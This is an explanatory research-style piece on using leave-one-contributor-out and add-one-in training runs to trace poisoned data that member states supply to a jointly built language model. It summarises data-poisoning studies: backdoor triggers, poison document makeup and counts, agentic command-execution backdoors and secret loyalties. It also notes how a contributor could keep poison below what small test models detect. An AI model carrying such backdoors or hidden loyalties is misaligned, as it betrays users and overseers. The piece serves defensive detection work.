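# Leave-one-contributor-out training runs to detect tampered data contributions

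## What leave-one-contributor-out testing is

Leave-one-contributor-out testing is a proposed check on AI models that several parties build together from pooled data. Testers train a set of small models, each on all the data except one party's contribution, and compare how the models behave. If an unwanted behaviour disappears when one party's data is left out, that data is the likely source. Here the parties are states, called *members* of the project. Each member supplies a corpus of training data for one joint model, and the others want to know whether it has tampered with that data.

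Shared models of this sort already exist on a small scale. Chile is leading the development of Latam-GPT, a language model trained on data from different countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to Marca Chile's *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026). Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* reports that the model has around 50 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a corpus of over 8 terabytes of text from more than 30 institutions, including court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. European countries have also agreed to set up a joint laboratory for frontier models, starting in the second quarter of 2027 with more than EUR 1 billion in initial funding, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.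 The laboratory would be another candidate if its members pool data.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has sketched a far more ambitious project. In its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), nine founding states jointly develop AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* lets members contribute money or "in-kind services or products", which could well include data, and its constraints on the AI are meant to prevent loyalty to any single country. Forethought lists harder information security as a drawback of involving more actors. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Washington may fear that letting allies into a US-led project raises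 the risk of successful espionage or sabotage by adversaries.

### Poisoned documents, backdoors and triggers

A language model learns in two main stages. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's parameters on a very large body of text until it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) well. In *fine-tuning*, they use a much smaller set of examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A national corpus would mostly go into pretraining.

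A *poisoned document* is a training document that somebody wrote or altered to give the model a behaviour its builders do not want. Often that behaviour is a *backdoor*, which appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the *trigger*. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made models write gibberish after the trigger and normal prose otherwise. They chose gibberish because it is easy to measure. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. At every model size they tried, 250 such documents were enough to create the backdoor. In separate fine-tuning experiments, they used a trigger to make a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

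Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor, because testers do not know which input triggers it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that Forethought labels rough, is mostly about *secret loyalties*, in which a model covertly pursues a hidden goal such as advancing one person's interests. The loyalty may wait for a trigger, such as a password, or operate all the time. The note lists a foreign power with advanced hacking capabilities among the possible attackers. A member of a joint project would not need to hack anything, because the project has asked it for data.

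### The leave-one-out effect

The testers ask a counterfactual question: would the model behave this way had member *k*'s data been absent? Answering it literally would mean training the joint model again without each member in turn. Small models stand in for it instead. The *full-data baseline* is a small model that learns from every member's data. An *ablation model* has the same small size and learns from everybody's data except one member's. For any behaviour that the testers can score as a number *B*, the *leave-one-out effect* of member *k* is

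effect of *k* = *B*(full-data baseline) − *B*(ablation model without *k*)

Suppose *B* is the percentage of harmful requests a model complies with when a certain phrase precedes them. If the baseline complies with 60% and the model trained without member 4's data complies with 5%, member 4 has an effect of 55 percentage points. The other ablation models are still trained on member 4's data, so they should stay near 60%, and the other members' effects should be near zero.

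The idea is older than its use on states. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, write the same quantity as *U*(*S*) − *U*(*S* without *n*), where *S* is the training set, *n* is one item in it and *U* scores the behaviour under study. They also explain why it disappoints when *n* is a single example: the effect is typically close to zero. In their experiment with a poisoned set of images, throwing away up to half of the training data at random did nothing to dislodge the wrong answer the poison had taught, presumably because enough poison remained. Leaving out one poisoned document among hundreds would be just as uninformative. Leaving out everything a member supplied removes all of that member's poison at once, and this is the main reason to make the member the unit of the test. (It also shows where the test is weak, since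 a second member with the same poison would keep the behaviour alive.)

For *N* members, the test takes at least *N* + 1 training runs: one baseline on all the data and *N* ablation models, each missing a different member's data. One run of each is rarely enough, because two runs that differ only in their *seed*, the random starting point, still produce models that behave somewhat differently. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scoring the influence of training examples, used the full design to check its scores against real retraining. For each of 50 seeds, *LoRIF* trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs of GPT2-small, a small language model. The 51 runs within a seed shared their starting point and data order, which reduced the random differences between them.

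A large effect shows that the behaviour depends on the member's data, but not that anyone tampered with it, because honest data has effects too. *PashtoCorp* (2026), which describes a collection of Pashto text, used a leave-one-out pretraining test to find which of six groups of sources were most useful. Removing the web crawl raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.06 to 6.58. Nothing was wrong with the crawl, which was the most useful group. Leaving out a member that supplies most of the pool's Portuguese or chemistry data will have a similar effect, and testers have to distinguish that from an effect that only sabotage would explain.

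### Searching and tracing back

The procedure has two uses, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

In a *search*, the project wants to know whether any of the data its members delivered is bad, either before or shortly after it trains the joint model. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so the testers have no particular behaviour to look for. They must choose what to measure, and they will want to measure many things. If the data contains a backdoor, the *N* + 1 models may behave alike on every ordinary prompt and differ only on inputs that contain the trigger. So if a search finds nothing, the pool may be clean, or the testers may not have tried the trigger.

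In *traceback*, someone has already seen the model misbehave and wants to know whose data caused it. The testers run the prompt that produced the bad output on every leave-one-out model and look for the one in which the behaviour is gone. They have only one behaviour to measure, and the prompt already contains the trigger, even if they don't know what it is.

Nearly all published work on identifying who poisoned a model is about traceback. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) defines traceback for a model that several data owners train together without showing one another their data. When a client reports a misclassified input after deployment, the traceback service ranks the owners by a responsibility score and accuses those above a threshold. *UTrace* also sets two requirements that apply directly to states. The service must recognise errors not caused by poisoning, because models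 make ordinary mistakes. It must also keep false accusations very rare, since they can have legal consequences for innocent owners. Between governments the damage would be diplomatic, and probably harder to undo.

Researchers have also applied traceback to federated learning and language models. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) covers systems in which participants keep their data and send in only model updates. For language models, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) sampled 5,000 fine-tuning examples, poisoned 5% of them, and tried to recover the poisoned ones from a prompt that triggered the backdoor. The best method did so almost perfectly, while methods that compare gradients (the parameter changes each example would cause) did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. However, the 5% poisoning rate made the task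 easier, and the rate in a pretraining corpus would be far lower.

### Why every document needs a supplier

To leave out member 4, the testers must be able to identify every document that member 4 supplied, and the whole inference depends on this. If member 4 adds poisoned documents to the pool with no label, or after the labelling is done, the ablation model "without member 4" is still trained on them. The behaviour persists, and member 4's measured effect is near zero. If the poisoned documents carry member 7's label instead, the behaviour disappears when member 7's data is left out, and the test wrongly attributes the poison to member 7.

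Forethought's note on data poisoning describes a standard that would meet the need. Under its Plan A, an AI company prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for another, audits the trained model for hidden goals, and tracks all training data "in a tamper-proof way". The company can then filter out poison before training, or keep the data and use it to inform audits afterward. Plan B omits the data tracking. Plan C also omits the protection against swapping, and the note's author suspects that frontier companies are now at Plan C. The note was written with companies in mind and does not propose leave-one-out runs, but a joint project would need Plan A's data tracking before it could start them.

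Current practice falls well short. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists how many tokens each source contributed, which is more than many developers disclose. The developers took the counts from the public datasets' descriptions and call them approximate. Such a list shows what went in, but it would not stop a determined contributor from adding something else, and it does not link each document to its contributor.

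Even a perfect record of suppliers can't always trace tampered data to the member responsible. Souly and colleagues, following earlier work, treat the public web as something an attacker can practically alter. A member could plant poison on web pages that an honest member later crawls, and the honest member would be correctly recorded as the supplier. Forethought suggests extra caution with data that a model generates midway through training. For leave-one-out purposes, such data also has no single supplier, because the model had already learned from every member's data.

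### What exists in print

The procedure draws on three bodies of work. One of them, data attribution, studies which training data caused which behaviour, and it supplies the leave-one-out effect. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls attribution for language models a fundamental open problem. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) divides the field into methods that infer an output's origin from the finished model and methods that put fingerprints or metadata into the corpus beforehand. Leave-one-contributor-out testing needs both a record made in advance and an inference from trained models.

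The closest relative of leave-one-contributor-out testing is Camel, a poisoning traceback system that Rose and colleagues review. Camel does leave-one-out testing without retraining. It approximately removes each data owner's data from the trained model and checks whether the reported error goes away. Rose and colleagues found that it works well against a single malicious owner but less well when the attacker spreads the poison over several. Their own method, which compares gradients, remained effective against ten attacks on image, text and malware data, but all ten targeted classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list.

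The practice of tagging data by contributor comes from collaborative learning. Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, trained one image classifier per contributor, using that contributor's labeled images and everyone else's images without their labels, and had the classifiers vote. On handwritten digits that carried a trigger, an ordinarily trained classifier got about 10% right and the vote got about 97% right. They did not try to identify the attacker. The method also depends on labels that can be removed, whereas in pretraining the model predicts the text itself.

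A handful of literature searches in October 2026 found no published test of the whole procedure on a language model that several states supplied with data, and no worked-out protocol. That is weak evidence that neither exists, but without such a test, any estimate of how well the method would work has to come from experiments on its parts.

### A project with ten members

Concrete numbers make those estimates possible. Take a project with ten members, one of which has planted a backdoor.

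| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Each member's corpus | 1 trillion tokens (1 billion documents of 1,000 tokens) |
| The whole pool | 10 trillion tokens (10 billion documents) |
| Joint model | 500 billion parameters |
| Full-data baseline and ablation models | 5 billion parameters each |
| Poison | 500 documents, all from one member |
| Poison in that member's corpus | 1 document in 2 million |
| Poison in the pool | 1 document in 20 million |
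| Minimum number of small runs | 11 |

The pool's 10 trillion tokens and the joint model's 500 billion parameters follow a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which Souly and colleagues also used. The poison is 500 documents, twice the 250 that sufficed in their experiments. Finding it by reading the data is impractical, because one person reading a document every second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to get through one member's corpus.

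By the same rule, a model with 5 billion parameters needs only 100 billion tokens, a hundredth of the pool, so the testers must also choose which hundredth to train the small models on.

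## Choosing the size of the ablation models and the data they see

How the testers choose that hundredth of the data determines how much of a member's poison the small models see. Whether this matters depends on how much poison a model needs to acquire a backdoor. Souly and colleagues ran what was then the largest pretraining experiment on that question.

### How much poison a model needs

The main experiment, published in October 2025, used models trained from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on the usual amount of text for its size, about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed in it at random. The experiment also included models at the two smaller sizes trained on half or double the usual amount of text. With three seeds for each of the 24 combinations, there were 72 models in total.

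The poison taught the models to write gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, the researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts of text with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Gibberish has high perplexity because random tokens are hard to predict. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was visibly degraded by that point.

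With 250 documents the attack worked at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents it failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016%, about a twentieth of that share, for the 13-billion-parameter model, yet the larger model was no harder to poison. If anything, the smallest model was the hardest. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, has published charts in which the smallest model ends with a rise of about 240 from 250 documents, against 400 or more for the other three. With 500 documents the four curves overlap.

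The runs on half and double the usual text matter most for ablation models, because they change the amount of clean data but not the size of the model. In Anthropic's charts, the 600-million-parameter model starts to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it trains on half the usual amount of text, the usual amount or double. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the range is about 100 to 200. So the backdoor appears at a certain count of poisoned documents, which doubling the clean text did not noticeably raise.

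Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor. They used Pythia, a family of open models with public training checkpoints. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. When they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on the attack's success.

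The count depends on the training recipe, though. In another experiment they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger, and varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Reaching 80% success took 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate and 90 at the lowest. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one backdoor and one training recipe. Testers should copy the joint model's recipe as closely as the smaller size allows.

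Further training on clean data wears a backdoor down. Once the Pythia model had learned to switch languages almost every time, the researchers kept training it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but with only three mixtures to compare they drew no rule from it. In a fine-tuning experiment that put all the poison first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought success close to zero. Targeted training is quicker still: 100 examples of German questions with English answers were enough to cut the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor's success rate to below 30%. (A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't write such examples.)

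If the joint model trains on the members' corpora in a particular order, the small models should follow the same order, since poison that arrives early has longer to fade. Testers should also examine the small models before and after fine-tuning. A gibberish backdoor can show up right after pretraining and disappear during fine-tuning. A backdoor that unlocks harmful requests shows up only after safety training, because until then the model complies with such requests even without the trigger.

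### Behaviours that need more poison

Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours, and Anthropic's summary leaves open whether the pattern holds for more complex ones. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the count rises steeply.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a command chosen by the attacker on the user's computer. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then fine-tuned them on clean data to act as agents. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. With 250 poisoned documents, and roughly the usual amount of text for each model, the success rate was 0% at all three sizes. With 2,500 documents it never exceeded 1.4%. With 50,000 it was 21% for the middle model and below 1% for the other two. Each figure comes from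 a single training run, so this variation may be noise.

In their main runs, Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, were poison. Average success over three seeds rose with model size, from 13% to 52% to 93%. The three seeds of the middle-sized model ranged from 24% to 84%.

A hidden loyalty also takes far more examples than a simple backdoor. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned existing models to encourage extreme action in favour of one particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would help that politician. They used about 60,000 synthetic conversations, including many in which the model was supposed to refuse. For comparison, they trained a backdoor with a fixed trigger, which reached nearly 100% success with fewer than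 1,000 examples. The share of poison again mattered little, as the loyalty still appeared in 55% to 65% of test conversations when they diluted the poison from 12.5% to 3.1% of the training data while keeping the model's total exposure to it about the same.

A member that wants a sophisticated behaviour probably has to plant many more than 250 documents, which gives the other members a better chance of finding some of them. Simple backdoors are the hard case when choosing the size of the runs, and the 500 documents in the running example are meant to represent one.

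### Design A: shrink the model and the data together

The obvious way to copy the joint training run with less compute is to shrink everything in proportion. The testers train the full-data baseline on a random 1% of every member's corpus, 100 billion tokens in all. They train each ablation model on a random sample of about 1.1% from each of the nine remaining members, so that every model trains on the same amount of text.

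This also removes most of the poisoned documents. Each of the 500 has a 1 in 100 chance of being in the baseline's sample, so the sample will contain about 5, and in 98% of draws between 1 and 10. Souly and colleagues could not create a backdoor with 100 poisoned documents. The baseline will almost certainly have no backdoor, and neither will the ablation model without the guilty member, so the leave-one-out effect will be zero even though the joint model trains on all 500.

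The problem is general. Suppose a backdoor takes *T* poisoned documents whatever the size of the model, and the testers keep a fraction *f* of the data. Then

poison needed to backdoor the joint model = *T*

poison needed before the small models show it = *T* / *f*

With *T* = 250 and *f* = 0.01, a member would have to plant about 25,000 documents, only one in 40,000 of its corpus, before the baseline picked up the backdoor. A member that plants between 250 and 10,000 documents can backdoor the joint model while leaving fewer than about 100 in the baseline, which was too few to backdoor a model in the experiments. Between 10,000 and 25,000 the outcome is uncertain, because nobody tested counts between 100 and 250. A member that knows the sampling rate can stay below the limit.

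A larger sample is of limited help because it also requires a larger model. To keep 250 of the 500 poisoned documents, the testers would need half the pool, or 5 trillion tokens. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, they would need a model with 250 billion parameters, half the size of the joint model.

Design A does work for tampering that is spread thickly through a corpus, because thinning leaves the share of bad text unchanged. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predict clean text after training on partly corrupted data. They found that the damage follows a power law in the poison rate:

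Δ ≈ *C* · *ε*^*a*

Here *ε* is the corrupted share of the training tokens, Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the runs. The exponent was not a whole number, which surprised them. If a small amount of poison only moved a well-trained model smoothly away from its best settings, the damage should grow with the square of *ε*. They attribute the difference to rare examples that carry a lot of the information in natural data.

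Δ depends on the rate of corruption, which is useful to the testers because thinning the data preserves that rate. If a member corrupts a tenth of its corpus, and this makes up 1% of the pool, it also makes up 1% of the baseline's 100 billion tokens. The loss of quality should therefore survive the thinning, and removing that member should improve the model. However, the fitted constants change with model size and with how far training has progressed, so the testers can use the small runs to detect that a member's data does damage, but not to estimate how much damage it would do to a model a hundred times larger.

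### Design B: shrink only the model

The testers can instead keep the model at 5 billion parameters and train it on all the data. The baseline trains on the full 10 trillion tokens, and each ablation model trains on the 9 trillion that remain when one member's data is left out. The baseline therefore trains on all 500 poisoned documents, while the model without the guilty member's data trains on none.

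This option is the most faithful to the original question of what the joint model would have done without member *k*. But an ablation model would train on 90 times the usual amount of text for its size, and Souly and colleagues tested at most double.

Their results give some reason for optimism. The formula they fitted to the success rates in the Pythia experiments doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. In the fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed grew only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is almost no growth. But they warn that other formulas could fit the same points, and 90 times is far beyond the range of their data.

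One reason to expect trouble is forgetting. In the most diluted of their successful runs, a 13-billion-parameter model with 250 poisoned documents, one poisoned document appeared about every billion tokens. In design B, one appears about every 20 billion tokens. The Pythia backdoor weakened over a stretch of clean training that comes to more than 3.6 billion tokens at its batch size, even though the model had learned the behaviour thoroughly. A model that trains on one poisoned document and then on 20 billion clean tokens may lose most of what it learned before the next one arrives. This is an inference, and nobody seems to have run the experiment.

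The other reason is model size. The main runs by Hu and colleagues are a smaller-scale version of design B, with the same text and poison and only the model changing. The 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on about eight times its usual amount of text, and its backdoor worked on 13% of prompts, compared with 93% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Those models differ in size by less than a factor of seven, while design B reduces the size by a factor of a hundred.

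Forgetting would also affect the joint model, since its poisoned documents are just as far apart. Nobody knows whether 500 documents can backdoor a model with 500 billion parameters, because the largest model in the pretraining experiments was 38 times smaller. Testers have to assume that they can. A project that relied on dilution for protection would depend on the same untested extrapolation, with more at stake.

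### Design C: add one member to trusted data

In an *add-one-in run* the testers turn the procedure around. They start from 100 billion tokens of trusted text, add the whole corpus of one member, and train a small model on the result. They do this once for each of the ten members, and they train one further model on the trusted text alone. The quantity of interest becomes

effect of adding *k* = *B*(trusted data + member *k*) − *B*(trusted data alone)

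where *B* is the score for the behaviour, as before. A leave-one-out run shows whether a behaviour needs a member's data. An add-one-in run shows whether that member's data is enough to produce it.

The guilty member's run contains all 500 poisoned documents in 1.1 trillion tokens. That is 11 times the usual amount of text for a 5-billion-parameter model, well beyond the doubling that Souly and colleagues tested but less extreme than design B. The gap between poisoned documents shrinks to about 2.2 billion tokens, roughly twice the gap in their most diluted successful run. If the project can afford larger models, a 55-billion-parameter model would restore the usual ratio of text to parameters.

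| On the running example | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text per small model | 100 billion tokens | 9 trillion tokens (10 trillion for the baseline) | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Compared with the usual amount | 1× | 90× (100× for the baseline) | 11× |
| Poisoned documents in a run that includes the guilty member | about 5 | 500 | 500 |
| Clean text between one poisoned document and the next | 20 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens | 2.2 billion tokens |
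| Documents a member must plant for 250 to reach the small model | 25,000 | 250 | 250 |

In design C, a member's honest data has an enormous influence on the model. A member's corpus makes up 10% of the text in design B's baseline, but 91% of the text in design C's add-one-in run. If a member supplies its national newspapers, the add-one-in model will probably sound like them and may favour that country's government even without tampering. Design C therefore suits tests for narrow behaviours that honest text would hardly ever teach, such as complying with harmful requests after a certain phrase, but it is a poor test for political slant.

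The scheme also needs 100 billion tokens that the members agree to trust. This text gives the ten models a common base of general ability. Without it, a model trained only on one country's court records would be hard to compare with one trained only on another's chemistry journals. Enough trusted text is hard to find because 100 billion tokens is about 100 million documents, too many to check by reading.

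A web crawl is not automatically safe. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows planted text from web pages through crawling and filtering, and Hu and colleagues cite it as showing that such text can get into realistic web-crawl pipelines. Sources that are easier to vouch for tend to be small. Wikipedia, for example, accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in a modern pretraining corpus, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of its tokens. Text that the project can show to be older than itself, such as archived crawls and digitised books, is safer because no member could have poisoned it to target this model.

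The trusted text doesn't have to be perfectly clean, however. Poison in it reaches all eleven models, so it can't by itself make one member look guilty. But it can hide a member's tampering. If a member has planted the same backdoor on the public web and in its corpus, the model trained only on trusted text may already have the backdoor, and adding the member's corpus would then change nothing.

The testers could get around the shortage by using a random 1% of the pool as the base for every add-one-in run. The thinning that makes design A fail helps here, because the sample contains only about 5 of any member's 500 poisoned documents, far too few for a simple backdoor. The testers would compare each run against design A's full-data baseline, which they may have trained already. A member that planted 25,000 documents would contaminate the 1% base, but design A should start to catch tampering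 at that amount. The argument depends on the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor staying about the same across models and behaviours, and on the members not acting together.

### What a small model may be too weak to show

Even if the training data contains all the poison, a small model won't help detect it unless the model can display the behaviour the poison teaches. The general evidence that data affects small and large models similarly is fairly encouraging. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets and compared their losses (their prediction errors) on six sets of test text. Ranking the datasets by loss gave much the same order for models with 57 million parameters as for models with 760 million, although the smaller models used 175 times less computation. At 370 times less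 computation, the agreement held on four of the six test sets and weakened on the other two, both of which test question answering.

They also found that the small models' losses tracked those of the large model even on some tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. Training data can therefore affect a small model's losses before the model can perform the task. Testers who know what bad output they are looking for should measure how probable each small model makes it, as well as whether the model ever produces it.

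The running example goes far beyond this evidence. Training a 5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 10,000 times less computation than training the joint model. To stay within a factor of 175, the ablation models in design A would need about 38 billion parameters and 760 billion tokens each. Even then, the baseline's sample would include only about 38 of the 500 poisoned documents. Khaddaj and colleagues also changed whole datasets and looked at average losses, so their result supports using small models to detect broad differences between members' data. It provides little evidence about a behaviour that 500 documents teach and one phrase triggers.

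The evidence on how model size affects poisoning is mixed. The gibberish backdoor worked about equally well in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The agent backdoor, however, was much stronger in larger models. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, also cites a study of 24 models in which larger ones learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poison more quickly. Where size makes a difference, it mostly makes the small models look safer than the large one. A backdoor that appears in a 5-billion-parameter model therefore deserves to be taken seriously, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that the large model is clean.

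The hardest tampering to detect with small ablation models is the kind that makes the joint model pursue a hidden goal. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish political bias, which they think standard tests can detect fairly easily, from basic backdoors and from sophisticated secret loyalties, where the model works out for itself how and when to help the attacker. They judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for such scheming, though models may acquire them in the near future. If the joint model could scheme but a 5-billion-parameter model could not, a test for scheming would find none in any of the small models, whichever member's data was left out.

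Lamerton and Roger's result does not remove this worry, even though their 1.5-billion-parameter model was as loyal as the 32-billion-parameter one. Their training conversations spelled out what the model should say and when, and a small model can learn to copy that without planning. They also fine-tuned models that already knew a good deal about the world, which a model trained only on design A's 100 billion tokens would not.

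It is unclear how much poison a real secret loyalty would take. One argument is that it must take a lot, because the loyalty has to carry over to situations that the poisoned documents never mention. The counterargument is that a large model already knows who a government is, what it wants and how a covert agent would behave, so the poison only has to connect that knowledge to the model's own behavior. If the counterargument is right, a few hundred documents could instill a loyalty in the joint model but never in a 5-billion-parameter one, and choosing between designs A, B and C would not fix that.

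Testers can still look for simpler signs that a small model can show. They might check whether adding member 4's corpus makes the model more likely to name member 4's government when it completes a sentence about whom it serves. An honest corpus from that country could have the same effect, so this result is a reason to read the member's data more closely, starting with the documents that mention AI systems and their loyalties.

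## What the runs cost and cheaper ways to leave a member out

Design A is far cheaper than the other two. To see by how much, start from a rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a language model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The forward pass, which predicts the next token, takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. The joint model in the running example has 500 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, so its training takes about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

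### The budget for each design

Suppose *N* members supply equal shares of a pool of *D* tokens. The joint model has *P* parameters and each small model has *p*. For one seed of design B, which trains the small models on all the data:

- one ablation model trains on (*N* − 1)/*N* of the pool, so the *N* ablation models together take 6 × *p* × *D* × (*N* − 1)
- the full-data baseline takes 6 × *p* × *D*

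The sum is 6 × *p* × *D* × *N*, while the joint run takes 6 × *P* × *D*. The size of the pool cancels, and with *r* seeds

cost of design B ÷ cost of the joint run = *r* × *N* × (*p*/*P*)

With three seeds, ten members and small models a hundredth of the joint model's size, that is 3 × 10 × 0.01, or 30%.

Design C uses less compute because each member's corpus goes into only one run per seed. If every run also includes *t* tokens of trusted text, design C's share of the joint run's compute is *r* × (*p*/*P*) × (1 + (*N* + 1) × *t*/*D*), which comes to 3.3% here. The number of members barely affects this share. With 27 members and the same pool, design B would use 81% of the joint run's compute and design C 3.8%.

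| Three seeds, ten members | Design A | Design C | Design B | Design B with 1-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small runs | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Total compute (FLOP) | 9.9 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Share of the joint run | 0.33% | 3.3% | 30% | 6% |
| Poisoned documents in a run that includes the guilty member | about 5 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Design A, the cheapest, misses the poison because it thins out the poisoned documents along with everything else. More seeds don't help, since for the price of design B the testers could train 3,000 models under design A, and almost certainly none would have the backdoor.

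Shrinking the models in design B to 1 billion parameters cuts the cost to 6%, but each model then trains on about 500 times the usual amount of text for its size, which is even further from anything Souly and colleagues tested. Using 55-billion-parameter models in design C would restore the usual ratio of text to parameters, but would cost 37%. Based on these figures, design C with 5-billion-parameter models looks like the best value for detecting a narrow backdoor, provided the project has text it can trust.

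### How large those sums are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The joint run in the running example uses about 6% of that. Epoch also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so some undisclosed runs in 2026 have probably passed Grok 4. If the joint project trained at Grok 4's scale and the small models stayed at a hundredth of the joint model's size, design B would still use 30% as much compute as the joint run. That would be 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the compute of the joint run in the running example.

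The money is easier to judge. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn FLOP into dollars as follows:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The cost estimates use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for Nvidia's H800 chip, and assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of that peak and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. At the midpoints, the joint run costs about $76 million, design A $250,000, design C $2.5 million and design B $23 million. At the extremes, the joint run could cost from $36 million to $170 million, and the other costs would rise or fall with it. Design B, the most expensive of the three designs, would take about 2% of the initial funding that European countries plan for their joint laboratory.

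Denain and Wu also estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6% over slightly later periods. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If a joint project divided its spending in the same way, design B would add between 3% and 7% to its research compute bill. This comparison is loose because it relies on three companies and estimates with wide error bars, but it suggests that a rich project could afford design B.

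Time also matters, because a search is most useful before the joint run begins. One ablation run in design B would take 1,000 H800s about 13 days at the middle of Denain and Wu's range. The testers can do all 33 runs at the same time if they have enough chips. By December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by most estimates, so all of design B would use less than half the compute of one such run.

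The cost becomes a problem when the project has to repeat the runs, so cheaper ways to leave a member out are useful. Members may deliver new data every few months, and testers may want many more seeds, or runs on random subsets of members.

### Branching from a shared checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's parameters at some point in training. If several runs begin with the same data, the testers can train on that data once, save a checkpoint and continue each run from it. The shared data must not include any from the member under test, which limits how much computation this saves.

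In design C, the shared part is the trusted text. Training on it once instead of eleven times saves 1 trillion of the 11.1 trillion tokens per seed, or 9%, because most of each run consists of the member's own corpus.

Design B allows larger savings. The testers train a model on the corpora of members 1 to 5 and save a checkpoint. The five ablation models that omit one of members 6 to 10 can all start from it. One copy continues on members 6 and 7, and the models that omit 8, 9 or 10 start from there. The testers keep splitting until every branch lacks exactly one member, then repeat the process with the two halves swapped. Training the ten ablation models this way takes 34 passes over a single member's corpus instead of 90, and one further pass turns one of them into a full-data baseline. With three seeds, the ablation models and baseline together use 10.5% of the joint run's compute instead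 of 30%.

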